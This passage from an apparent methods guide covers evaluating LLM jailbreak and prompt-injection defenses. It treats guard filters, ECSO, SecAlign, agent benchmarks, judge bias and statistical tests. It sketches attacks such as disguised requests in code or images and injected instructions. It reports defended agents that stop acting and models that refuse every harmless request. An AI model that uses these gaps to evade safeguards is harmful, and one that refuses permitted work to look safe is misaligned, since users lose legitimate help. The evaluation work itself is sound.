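| InternVL3, image | 0% | 8% | 7% | −1 |
| Pixtral, text | 100% | 45% | 0% | −45 |
| Pixtral, image | 0% | 60% | 59% | −1 |

WildGuard has a guard share of 100% for text on both models, but it prevents nine times as many successful attacks on Pixtral as on InternVL3. Without any filter, InternVL3 refused 96 of the 100 typed requests, while Pixtral refused only 14. Moving the request into an image makes the filter fail completely on both models. Pixtral's defended ASR rises by 59 points, of which 15 are baseline shift and 44 are DiD. On InternVL3, the DiD is only 4 points.

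The guard share can also fall when the filter hasn't changed. If a filter blocks 30 prompts and the model refuses 10 of the rest, the guard share is 75%. With the same filter and a more cautious model that refuses 60 of the rest, the guard share is 33%.

A refusal also does not always prevent harm, because a model may refuse and then partly answer. Zhang and colleagues used separate judges for refusal and harm, and 5.2% of 5,000 responses counted as both refusals and harmful. In the example with 28 blocks, InternVL3 itself refused 34 times, but 13 of those responses also counted as harmful. Evaluators therefore need to count refusals and successful attacks separately instead of calculating one from the other.

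### The unrelated image that made a defense look strong

Zhang and colleagues also tested ECSO, a defense for models that accept images. The model first answers the prompt as usual. If the prompt includes an image, ECSO then prompts the model to classify its answer as harmful or not. If the model classifies it as harmful, ECSO has it describe the image and answer the request again using the description instead of the image. If there is no image, ECSO returns the first answer.

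The researchers attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with requests hidden in programs, both with and without an image of an unrelated typed caption about a mountain landscape.

| | ASR, no image | ASR, unrelated image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 69% | 64% | −5 |
| ECSO | 68% | 5% | −63 |
| Defense effect | −1 | −59 | DiD: −58 |

Without a defense, the image had little effect on the model, changing the ASR by between −9 and +4 points across five models and two attacks. With ECSO, a blank white image lowered the ASR about as much as the caption did, so the image just activated ECSO, which was not using anything in the picture.

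The test software had filled ECSO's follow-up questions with the original request, but a deployed version would have only the disguised one, so these results don't show that ECSO works well once switched on. When Zhang and colleagues used the disguised request, adding the image lowered the ASR by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a 13-point fall to a 7-point rise). A rerun gave a drop of 11 points, also not significant. ECSO may still help in some cases, because three of the seven combinations of model and attack showed drops of 15 to 27 points with the disguised request.

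To find out why the original request helped so much, the researchers gave it to one step of ECSO at a time. They expected the harm check to matter most, because that step decides whether ECSO replaces the first answer. The table gives ASRs for the program attack.

| Step that received the original request | InternVL3 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 52% |
| Harm check | 45% | 49% |
| Image description | 43% | 45% |
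| Final answer | 30% | 26% |
| All three | 12% | 29% |

Only the final-answer step had a significant effect. Much of ECSO's apparent benefit seems to have come from the evaluation removing the disguise and asking the model a plainly harmful question, rather than from ECSO getting better at detecting the attack. With the formal-logic attack, no single step had a significant effect, so this explanation is well supported for only one of the two attacks.

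Another defense, SemanticSmooth, rewords the prompt several times and chooses an answer by vote. On InternVL3, it cut the program attack's ASR from 57% to 2% or 3%, whichever version of the request its voting step received. Its protection comes from the rewording, which always starts from the attacker's text. Evaluators can look for problems like ECSO's by logging the exact text each step of a defense receives and checking that a deployed copy would receive the same text.

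### Did the model handle the attacker's text or drop it?

Some defenses target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. A model can resist by treating the instructions as ordinary text or by leaving them out of its output. The attack counts as failed either way, but leaving text out can spoil a translation or an edited document.

In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built 1,168 test cases to tell these outcomes apart. In one, the user asks for every university mentioned in a passage, and the attacker inserts the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the attacker answers "California." A model that treats the question as part of the passage adds Stanford to the list, and a model that drops the question leaves Stanford out.

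Without a defense, Llama 3.1 8B followed the instructions in the inserted text in 49.1% of cases. SecAlign, a defense that trains the model to follow the user's instruction over the attacker's, lowered the rate to 0.7%. DefensiveTokens, another defense, places five special tokens before the input and lowered the rate to 1.9%. An evaluator who looked only at those rates would consider the defenses almost equally good.

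Hermon and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the undefended model had obeyed the attacker. With SecAlign, the model correctly handled the inserted text as part of the material in 54.0% of these cases (repair) and left it out in 36.6% (suppression). DefensiveTokens repaired only 26.8% and suppressed 60.3%. Suppression may be harmless or even desirable in a summary, but in a translation it is a mistake that the ASR doesn't measure.

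When an attack fails, the output can also be worse than one that only omits the inserted text. A third defense, ASIDE, changes the model's internal design to keep instructions separate from other text. With ASIDE, Llama obeyed the attacker in 5.7% of cases, but 35.7% of outputs matched neither the correct answer nor the answer with the inserted text left out. Excluding the cases where Llama obeyed, at least 30% of all outputs were something else, such as refusals, off-topic replies or incoherent text.

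Suppression, like the ASR, has to be compared with an undefended baseline. In the main tests, Llama dropped the inserted text in 7.7% of cases without a defense, 26.1% with SecAlign and 53.7% with DefensiveTokens, so the defenses caused most of the suppression. The researchers also tested agents on 252 tasks involving tools, where the undefended Llama already dropped the text in 59.1% of cases and the SecAlign version did so in 62.7%, a difference of only 3.6 percentage points.

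### Agents that do nothing and models that refuse everyone

An agent that takes no action cannot carry out an attacker's instructions. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) found that such inaction explains much of the apparent success of some defenses. The paper used Agent Security Bench, a public set of 400 cases in which an agent has two legitimate tools and one belonging to the attacker. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the attacker's tool.

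One defense wraps a warning around the user's task. On Mistral-Nemo-12B, the warning stopped 110 attacks that had succeeded without it. In 76 of them (69%), the agent called no tools and only wrote out plans. The same happened in 54% of stopped attacks on Qwen3.5-9B and 35% on Llama-3.1-8B. A separate test ruled out chance details of the setup, such as the order of the tools, as the cause of the drops in attack success rate on the three models.

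Because an attack can succeed only in a run with a tool call,

ASR = share of runs with a tool call × ASR among those runs

The table applies this formula to the warning and to another defense, which puts markers around the user's task. Each entry gives the rate without the defense, then the rate with it.

| Defense and agent | Runs with a tool call | ASR among those runs | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
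| Warning, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 94.6% → 40.8% | 32.8% → 11.9% | 31.0% → 4.9% |
| Markers, Qwen3.5-9B | 80.8% → 44.2% | 24.5% → 26.0% | 19.8% → 11.5% |
| Markers, Qwen3-8B | 50.2% → 82.5% | 19.4% → 33.6% | 9.8% → 27.8% |

The markers lowered Qwen3.5-9B's overall ASR without making the agent more resistant when it acted. On Qwen3-8B, they made the agent act more often, and the overall ASR nearly tripled. On Mistral-Nemo-12B, the ASR also fell among runs with a tool call, so the warning seems to have done more than stop the agent from acting.

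That last comparison could mislead, because the defense affects which runs include a tool call. If the warned agent acted mainly when attacks were weak, its ASR in those runs would fall even if it were no better at resisting attacks. The 34 stopped attacks in which the agent still called a tool are better evidence, because each had succeeded in the undefended arm.

Measuring useful work sometimes reveals inaction. Llama-3.1-8B completed 50.5% of its legitimate tasks without the warning and 17.0% with it. But Mistral-Nemo-12B completed 2.3% in both cases, because it could hardly do the tasks even without the warning, and only the count of tool calls showed that it had largely stopped acting.

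For chatbots, the equivalent check is to send harmless requests through both arms. Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE, a defense that tells the model to check each request for harm before answering. With SAGE and the unrelated image, the ASR on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 1% for one attack and 0% for the other, but the model also refused all 100 harmless requests. The undefended arm changes how much of this to blame on SAGE:

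| Harmless requests refused | No image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 11% | 78% |
| SAGE | 91% | 100% |

SAGE adds 80 points of needless refusals without the image but only 22 with it, because the image alone makes the model refuse most harmless requests. A comparison with an equally cautious undefended model would show whether SAGE does anything besides refuse more often. The harmless requests should also resemble real use. WildGuard wrongly blocked 13% or 78% of them, depending on which ones the researchers chose.

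### Failed runs that count as safe

Agent Security Bench has only two verdicts, so a run that never tested the agent counts as a failed attack. Bounite and Iklassov discovered this by accident. Their test software sent messages in a format that two of the models did not accept, and in four runs the server rejected all 400 requests. The benchmark reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% for each of these runs.

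Partial failures are harder to notice. With the markers, the server rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 requests to Mistral-Nemo-12B, compared with 4 without them. The benchmark's overall ASR was almost the same with the markers (30.0%) as without them (30.5%), but among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the markers raised the ASR from 30.3% to 35.6%.

Bounite and Iklassov recommend a third verdict, "inconclusive," for rejected requests, crashes and similar failures. A run in which the agent chooses not to act doesn't count as inconclusive, because the agent did face the attack. Evaluators should report the number of inconclusive runs in each arm, since dropping them can bias the comparison if they are more common in hard cases than in easy ones, or the reverse.

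The missing results also mean that the ASR can only be known to within a range. In one run with the markers, 120 attacks succeeded, 209 failed and 71 were inconclusive. The ASR is 30.0% if none of the 71 would have succeeded and 47.8% if all of them would have. A developer who counts rejected requests as safe always reports the bottom of the range, so a defense can look better just because it makes the software fail more often.

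### Judges that make different mistakes in each arm

A judge that is equally unreliable in both arms is a fairly mild problem. By the earlier formula for a faulty judge, the measured defense effect is the true effect multiplied by TPR − FPR, so the judge makes a real effect look smaller but does not create one where none exists.

A judge whose error rates differ between arms can make a useless defense look effective. In this invented example, 40% of attacks truly succeed in both arms, so the defense has no effect. The judge wrongly flags 5% of failed attacks as successes in both arms. It recognizes 90% of successes in the undefended arm but only 60% in the defended arm, perhaps because the defended model begins harmful answers with a warning.

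undefended ASR as measured = 0.90 × 40% + 0.05 × 60% = 39%

defended ASR as measured = 0.60 × 40% + 0.05 × 60% = 27%

The defense seems to remove 12 points. If the judge made this mistake only in the new condition, the difference-in-differences would be −12 points, and the useless defense would seem to have become stronger.

Differences like this are plausible because attacks and defenses change how models write. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and model, and that many judges performed close to random guessing. Judges that did well on one model's outputs did worse on other models and defenses.

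In the largest comparison, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026, *Position*) ran two popular judges on 5,269,564 responses from 25 models under 10 attacks. The StrongREJECT judge consistently gave lower ASRs than the HarmBench judge, as its stricter definition of success would suggest. The gap varied by up to 25% across attacks and up to 24% across models, so it may not cancel out when comparing arms, as a constant gap mostly would. It differed considerably even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B, which is much like comparing a defended model with its undefended original. Without human labels for these responses, the study can't show which judge was wrong in each case.

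The same study does have human labels for a smaller case, which used 313 harmful prompts that attackers had tried to disguise. An automated judge rated 87.5% of answers from OpenAI's o1 as safe and 78.9% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a highly significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated 92% and 90% as safe, which was not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had underrated the safety of both models, but Claude's by more.

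Judges' errors can also make a defense look less effective than it is. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges produce more false alarms on models trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful output.

Using several judges helps, though they may all miss the same problems. When Zhang and colleagues had four judges score the same responses to program attacks, the ASRs differed by a factor of two to four, mostly because the judges differed on whether unfinished code counted as a success. Adding the image still lowered the ASR under all four judges when ECSO had the original request. That agreement supports the direction of the change, but it could not have revealed that the test gave ECSO the wrong text.

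Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defense. To estimate a defense effect, the evaluator needs a sample from each arm, and for a DiD, one from each of the four cells. The people labeling the outputs shouldn't know which arm each came from. Their labels give the judge's TPR and FPR in each cell, and rearranging the earlier formula corrects the ASR:

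corrected ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In the invented example, this gives 34 ÷ 85 in the undefended arm and 22 ÷ 55 in the defended arm, or 40% in both. But the correction is still imprecise with 100 labels. If 40 of the 100 defended outputs are real successes and the judge flags 24 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its TPR runs from about 45% to 74%. Even if the other figures were known exactly, the corrected ASR could range from about 32% to 55%. A sample that size can reveal a badly biased judge, but it usually can't confirm a defense effect of a few percentage points.

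## Telling a real effect from noise

A DiD will rarely be exactly zero, even when the defense's effectiveness hasn't changed and the judge makes no mistakes. A different sample of prompts, or a second run of the same prompts, would give slightly different rates in each of the four cells. Evaluators therefore need to know how large a DiD could arise by chance alone.

### How many prompts a DiD needs

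The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For an ASR of p measured on n independent prompts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). To compare two models, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, squares their standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. A DiD combines four rates, so the same rule gives

standard error of DiD = √[(U₀(1 − U₀) + D₀(1 − D₀) + U₁(1 − U₁) + D₁(1 − D₁)) ÷ n]

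With 100 prompts per cell and every rate near 30%, the standard error of the DiD is √(4 × 0.21 ÷ 100), or 9.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 18 points. A measured DiD of +15 points would therefore be compatible with the defense weakening by as much as 33 points or strengthening by as much as 3.

To plan a test, an evaluator picks the smallest change worth detecting, δ, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a change of that size if it exists. For 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, Miller's sample-size formula extends to

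n per cell = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

Detecting a 10-point DiD takes about 660 prompts per cell, or 2,640 runs in all.

Finding out whether the defense works at all takes far fewer prompts than estimating the DiD. It requires only the main effect, which is half the sum of the defense's effects in the two conditions, while the DiD is the difference between them. The sum and the difference of two independent estimates have the same standard error, so the main effect has half the standard error of the DiD. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the DiD needs four times as many prompts to reach the same precision.

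| Prompts per cell | 95% interval, main effect | 95% interval, DiD | DiD detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 | ±18.0 | 26 points |
| 165 | ±7.0 | ±14.0 | 20 points |
| 660 | ±3.5 | ±7.0 | 10 points |
| 2,640 | ±1.7 | ±3.5 | 5 points |

If the DiD is half as large as the main effect, detecting it takes 16 times the sample. A test just big enough to show that a defense works will usually be far too small to show whether the defense has weakened.

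### Using the same prompts in both arms

These figures assume that each cell has its own prompts. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so an arm can have a high ASR just because it happened to get more of the easy ones. If both arms receive the same prompts, much of this variation cancels. The evaluator subtracts the undefended result from the defended result for each prompt and calculates the standard error from the spread of those differences.

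Pairing multiplies the variance of the DiD by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the results in any two cells. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 prompts give an interval of ±13 points instead of ±18, and 330 are enough to detect a 10-point DiD. Pairing the arms within each condition is enough for this reduction, so the old and new conditions can use different prompts if necessary.

Pairing does not remove the variation between runs of the same prompt. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, repeatedly reran agents from the moment they read a malicious instruction. For most of the models, two runs of the same task had the same outcome in 90% to 99% of cases when the model acted without reasoning first, but in only 65% to 94% when it reasoned. The overall ASR varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 3.4 points between runs, but that is still enough to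 hide a small effect. On a set of travel tasks, reasoning lowered one model's ASR by 4.6 points, but 14% of comparisons that used a single run per task showed an increase.

Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, to zero may not avoid this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that outputs can still vary at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behavior and can increase the variation between prompts.

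Both documents recommend running each prompt several times instead. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much this can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that each solve about half of them, the smallest statistically significant difference is 11 points with unpaired scores, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Wang found that in paired comparisons, scores usually vary more between repeated answers to the same question than between questions. This evidence comes from tests of ability, so an evaluator should run a small pilot before assuming the same is true of attacks.

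### What counts as one observation

Repeated runs can also make a result look more precise than it is. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports an attack on a system that answers questions about building rules, with three attempts at each of 150 targets. The attack never succeeded on 93 targets, succeeded once on 24, twice on 14 and every time on 19.

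The mean success rate from these counts is 24%. One run per target would give a 95% interval of about ±6.9 points, and three runs narrow it to ±5.7. Even unlimited runs would leave about ±5.0, because the 150 targets are a sample. Treating the 450 runs as independent would give ±4.0, which is narrower than even unlimited runs on those targets could justify.

The ASR also depends on the rule for combining repeated runs. The study counts a target as successfully attacked if at least two of the three runs succeed, which gives an ASR of 22%. Requiring only one success would give 38%. Both arms must therefore use the same rule and the same number of runs.

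The unit of replication is whatever an evaluator would have to sample again to test the claim. For a claim about attacks of a certain kind, the unit is the attack, not the run. A claim about models in general needs a sample of models, because thousands of prompts on one model still amount to one observation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the larger population of similar questions. The interval is wider for the population, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population.

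The difficulty of telling a real effect from noise is clearest when counts are small. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that one set of defenses allowed harm in 2 of 36 attack runs. Both were repeats of the same test case, so the study does not count them as independent failures.

Prompts can also be related without being identical. Attack tests often reword one harmful request several times or put it into several jailbreak templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so five versions of one request provide less information than five separate requests. Statisticians call such a group of related prompts a cluster. Miller calculated standard errors on real test results with and without adjusting for clusters. The adjusted error was 1.9 times as large as the unadjusted one on a set of math problems translated into several languages, and 3 times as large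 on a set with many questions about each passage.

Suppose the 100 prompts in each cell are 20 requests, each worded five ways, with a correlation of 0.5 between versions. If every cell has its own requests, the interval for the DiD widens from ±18 points to about ±31. If all cells share the same 20 requests, the evaluator can average the versions of each request, calculate one DiD per request and calculate the interval from the spread of those 20 values. Another method is to resample whole requests many times, keeping each one's five versions together, and see how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrased questions, and cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

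### Testing many attacks at once

An evaluator who tests a defense against 20 new attacks gets 20 DiDs. If the defense has not changed and the tests are independent, there is still a 64% chance that at least one DiD will be significant at the 5% level.

Holm's correction controls this risk. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. The correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied the correction to nine models' published scores on a test with 14,042 questions. Nine models give 36 pairwise comparisons, and after correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. A paired test might have confirmed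 more of the gaps, but the published scores did not allow one.

The correction for multiple comparisons must count every comparison the evaluator ran, including those left out of the write-up. Choosing one main DiD in advance avoids most of the resulting loss in statistical power.

### Twenty prompts per model

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) compared seven models on 250 attack prompts each. They tested four defenses on only two of the models, with 20 prompts per model and one run per prompt. One defense changed nothing, and the table shows the other three. The last column is the defense effect on Llama minus the effect on Mistral, with an interval calculated from the reported rates assuming independent cells.

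| Defense | Mistral-7B ASR | Llama-3.1-8B ASR | Difference in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 50% → 35% | 45% → 25% | −5 ± 42 |
| Safety reminder | 50% → 10% | 45% → 5% | 0 ± 35 |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 50% → 60% | 45% → 5% | −50 ± 39 |

The safety reminder seems to work equally well on both models, but its true effects could differ by 35 points in either direction. The keyword filter's results are even less informative about differences between models.

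Only paraphrasing has an interval that excludes zero, but that interval runs from 11 to 89 points, and the approximation behind it is poor when a cell has only one success, as Llama's defended cell does. The apparent harm to Mistral is a rise from 10 successes to 12. Even if the same 10 prompts succeeded both times and two others joined them, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.5. Niloy and Rahaman say this difference is too small to support a strong claim.

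The judge was also a problem, and a larger sample would not have fixed it. It counted an answer as a success unless the answer was very short or contained a phrase from a list of refusals, and it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. In the main test, it gave Llama-3.1-8B an ASR of 40.8% and the older Llama-3-8B 16.8%. With 250 prompts per model, that gap is about six standard errors. A second judge, a language model, gave 18.4% and 17.2%. Standard errors reflect only mistakes that vary between prompts or runs, so they do not reflect a mistake that the software makes every time.

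### How the order of tools changed the results

The order in which an agent sees its tools can cause a similar problem, as Bounite and Iklassov found in the 400 cases of Agent Security Bench. The benchmark's program collects the tool names in a Python set, which has no fixed order. The order depends on a number called the hash seed, and Python normally draws a new one each time the program starts. The seed is unrelated to the agent, the attack or any defense.

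The researchers ran seven downloadable models on servers configured to give identical results on repeated runs, then changed only the seed. On Llama-3.1-8B, pairs of seeds gave different verdicts in 14.2% of cases on average and 17.0% at most. The ASR varied by at most 5 points because the attacks that began to succeed partly offset those that began to fail. Gemma-3-27B had an ASR of 8.2% with each of two seeds, even though 7.0% of its verdicts differed between them.

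To check that tool order was responsible, Bounite and Iklassov made 20,770 comparisons, each of one case under two seeds. The verdict changed in 1,313 of them, but never in the 5,439 where both seeds happened to produce the same order.

Fixing the tool order makes the results repeatable but doesn't make them representative. In this benchmark, the attackers' tools have capitalized names, like DiagnosisManipulation, and the legitimate tools have lowercase names. Computers normally sort capitals first, so alphabetical order puts the attacker's tool at the top of the list. Switching from reverse alphabetical to alphabetical order raised Llama-3.1-8B's ASR from 29.5% to 48.2%. It also widened the gap between that model and Mistral-Nemo-12B from 0.4 to 12.6 points.

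If the defended and undefended arms use different orders, part of the measured defense effect can come from the order. Using the same order in both arms removes the part of the order's effect that is the same in both, but the defense might still work better under some orders than others.

### A worst-case test

Bounite and Iklassov propose a strict test of whether such details could account for a defense effect:

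1. Run both arms at one seed, then run both again at a second seed chosen in advance or at random.
2. For each arm, calculate the share of cases whose verdict changed between the seeds.
3. Add the two shares to get the margin.
4. Attribute the effect to the defense only if it exceeds the margin at both seeds.

Each changed verdict moves an arm's ASR up or down by one case, so the ASR cannot move by more than the share of verdicts that changed. The difference between two arms can therefore move by at most the sum of the two shares, and it moves that far only if every change pushes it in the same direction. If the defense effect is larger than that sum, these changes cannot cancel or reverse it.

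One of the tested defenses repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the ASR by 4.5 points at one seed and 1.8 at the other. Changing the seed altered 59 of the 400 undefended verdicts and 44 of the defended ones, so the margin is (59 + 44) ÷ 400, or 25.8 points, far larger than either reduction. The table compares this result with three others, including those for the warning and the markers around the user's task.

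| Defense and agent | Effect at each seed, in points | Margin | Attributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated task, Llama-3.1-8B | −4.5, −1.8 | 25.8 | No |
| Repeated task, Qwen3-32B | −18.5, −16.0 | 21.0 | No |
| Warning, Mistral-Nemo-12B | −26.2, −25.1 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Markers, Qwen3-8B | +18.0, +20.5 | 8.0 | Yes, as an increase |

The test attributed five effects across 18 combinations of defense and agent. It is conservative. For example, Qwen3-32B's undefended ASR varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds, yet a drop of at least 16 points failed the test because many individual verdicts had changed in both directions.

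The test does not guard against every order, because another seed might change more verdicts than the two the evaluator tried. When the researchers used the largest change between any two undefended seeds, one of the five attributions no longer held.

### Averaging over matched orderings

Small effects need a different method. Bounite and Iklassov replaced the benchmark's tool order with a random shuffle for each case, generated from a recorded key. The hash seed then no longer affected any verdict for any of the seven models. They could run both arms under the same key, giving each case the same tool order with and without the defense, and repeat the comparison under other keys.

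This form of pairing matches the orderings as well as the cases. When the two arms used different sets of six keys, repeating the task seemed to lower Llama-3.1-8B's ASR by 3.2 points. But the undefended ASR was 1.6 points higher under one set than under the other, which made the drop look smaller. With eight matched keys, the average drop was 4.6 points.

Because that result was exploratory, the researchers wrote down a plan and ran eight new keys. The ASR fell under all eight, by 3.5 to 6.0 points and by 4.8 on average. If the defense had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. Only 2 of the 256 possible combinations of signs give an average at least this far from zero, so the p-value is 0.008, or 0.016 after correction for the two comparisons in the plan. The same defense had no detectable effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

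The two methods give different results for Llama-3.1-8B because they test different claims. The worst-case test checks whether an effect would keep its direction under any ordering that changes no more verdicts than the evaluator measured. This is useful when a developer with a stake in the result may have picked the seed. Failing the test doesn't mean that the defense has no effect.

The matched test supports the claim that the defense lowers the attack success rate (ASR) on average over random tool orderings. It doesn't establish the effect under the one order a particular product uses, or when an attacker can choose where the malicious tool appears. Neither test shows why the ASR fell. Much of the decrease attributed to the defense came from agents that had stopped acting.

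Both tests reuse the same 400 cases, so neither shows that the effect would carry over to new attacks. The cases also come from only ten scenarios, so the result depends on what counts as one observation. The effect of alphabetical order on Mistral-Nemo-12B had a corrected p-value of 0.0002 when the researchers treated each case as independent, but a p-value of 0.41 when they treated each scenario as one observation.

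Both methods also work for a DiD. For the worst-case test, the margin becomes the sum of the shares of changed verdicts in all four cells, so only a very large DiD is likely to pass. For the matched test, the evaluator calculates a DiD under each ordering and tests the signs in the same way. This takes at least six orderings, because with five, the p-value is 0.06 even if every DiD has the same sign.

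## Comparing a defense across vendors and models

A defense that clearly works on one model may do little on another, or even make it less safe. To find out, an evaluator runs a defended and an undefended arm on each vendor's model and compares the two defense effects:

vendor difference = defense effect on B − defense effect on A

Comparing a defense across vendors uses the same arithmetic as the DiD, with a second vendor in place of the new condition. If a filter lowers the ASR from 40% to 10% on vendor A's model and from 20% to 15% on vendor B's, the vendor difference is +25 points. This difference is harder to explain than a DiD because a careful evaluator changes one thing between conditions, while two vendors' products differ in many ways.

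### What a vendor difference mixes together

| What may differ | How to deal with it |
|---|---|
| The model and its safety training | Run an undefended arm for every vendor |
| Filters that the vendor runs | Ask for unfiltered access, or limit the claim to the service as sold |
| Default settings, such as reasoning effort and output length | Keep them equal in both arms, then repeat with settings matched across vendors |
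| The version of the model, or the company hosting it | Record which version and host produced each answer |
| The defense itself, if each vendor's own model runs it | Run the defense on one fixed model |
| The attacks, if the attacker tailors them to each model | Replay the same attacks on every model |

Evaluations can attribute answers to the wrong model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, discarded 2,000 answers collected for Google's Gemini 3 Pro because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. The scoring program also couldn't read 3.0% of Gemini's multiple-choice answers when they came through an intermediary called OpenRouter, where a limit on output length applied, compared with 0.6% through Google's own services. The program counted unreadable answers as wrong, so the choice of host accounted for part of Gemini's apparent risk.

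### A ranking of finished products

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ranked the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI by how well they resisted requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. In tests in June and July 2026, they found many jailbreaks that worked reliably on the Google and SpaceXAI models and none that did on the Anthropic and OpenAI models. The ranking is useful to people choosing among those products, who need to know only how safe each one is as sold.

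The ranking can't show which part of a product made it safe. The researchers reached every model through its vendor's service, so each result measures the combined effect of the model's safety training and the vendor's added filters. Two products could both have an attack success rate of 2%, one because its model refuses nearly every attack, and the other because its model would comply with 60% of attacks but a filter blocks almost all of those.

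This matters to a developer who wants to copy the safest vendors. Timm and colleagues recommend layered filters and say that the most robust safeguards appear to result from more than a year of work on such layers. They may well be right, but confirming it would require testing the same models with the filters switched off, which usually takes the vendor's help. The guard share is an easier but partial check, where the service's responses reveal it.

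Differences in settings probably don't explain the ranking, because they should have made the safest products look worse. Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, but the study screened the two top-ranked models at medium reasoning effort and the other two at high. The top two also had a far higher limit on output length than Gemini, so their harmful answers had more room to finish.

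The scoring is a little less certain. People checked a sample of answers and found that the automated judge had missed about a quarter of the real jailbreaks of the Google and SpaceXAI models. The sample contained no real jailbreaks of the Anthropic and OpenAI models, so the judge's miss rate for those two vendors is unknown.

A vendor's place in such a ranking also applies only to one version of its product. Between two releases of SpaceXAI's Grok, the reliable jailbreaks for biological weapons disappeared, while those in the other areas stayed about as common or became more common. Without an unfiltered arm, we can't tell whether the model or its filters had changed.

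### Guardrails in a simulated control room

*NRT-Bench* tested its own defense both on and off. Five AI agents operate a simulated nuclear plant while an attacker sends them misleading messages, and an attack succeeds if the plant loses a critical safety function. The defense is a stack of ten guardrails, including signature checks on messages and a rule that two agents must approve major actions. The researchers crossed the stack with the state of the plant and the presence of a safety advisor, another AI agent. Each cell had about 72 attack sessions.

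| Plant and advisor | GPT-5.4-mini's ASR, without → with guardrails | Effect | Claude Haiku 4.5's ASR, without → with guardrails | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, advisor | 18.1% → 1.4% | −16.7 | 33.3% → 43.1% | +9.8 |
| Normal, no advisor | 26.4% → 20.8% | −5.6 | 38.2% → 33.3% | −4.9 |
| Accident, advisor | 40.3% → 29.2% | −11.1 | 33.3% → 33.3% | 0 |
| Accident, no advisor | 23.6% → 29.2% | +5.6 | 40.8% → 44.4% | +3.6 |
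| Average | | −6.9 | | +2.1 |

*NRT-Bench* concludes that the sign of the effect depends on the model, not the configuration. The table doesn't support this, because each model has both a rise and a fall. The two models respond almost identically without the advisor, and nearly all of the difference between them comes from the rows with the advisor.

Chance could also explain much of this. If we treat the sessions as independent, the 95% interval around Claude's rise of 9.8 points is about ±16, so the study doesn't establish that the guardrails harmed it. Averaged over the four rows, the two models' effects differ by 9 points, ±10. The gap of 26.5 points in the first row is harder to attribute to chance, even after correcting for the four comparisons. But each model ran with a single random seed, and the paper says that the largest effects in single cells need repeating.

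The rows with an advisor are also hard to compare across models because the defense itself differs. The same model plays every role in a team, so a Claude team has a Claude advisor and a GPT team has a GPT advisor. With the guardrails on and the plant in its normal state, adding the advisor cut GPT's ASR from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised Claude's from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, the Claude advisor approved many requests from attackers posing as authorities, while the GPT advisor rejected the same requests. Using one fixed model as the advisor for both teams would show whether the agents or their advisors made the difference.

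The attacks also differed, because the attacker wrote new messages for each model. Over the whole experiment, the ASR was 37.5% for Claude and 23.7% for GPT. When the researchers replayed 149 identical recorded sessions against both models, that 13.8-point gap disappeared, with an ASR of 8.7% for Claude and 11.4% for GPT. The replayed sessions were a curated set, which may be why both rates were so much lower.

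*NRT-Bench* also emphasizes how little the models' failures overlapped in that replay. Of the 149 sessions, 50 succeeded against at least one of the four models and none succeeded against all four. But we would expect similar counts if each model failed at random at its own overall rate: about 55 sessions would succeed against at least one model, and almost certainly none against all four. The small overlap could therefore reflect different weak points or chance, and running each session several times per model would separate the two explanations.

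### Safety instructions and checks on tool calls

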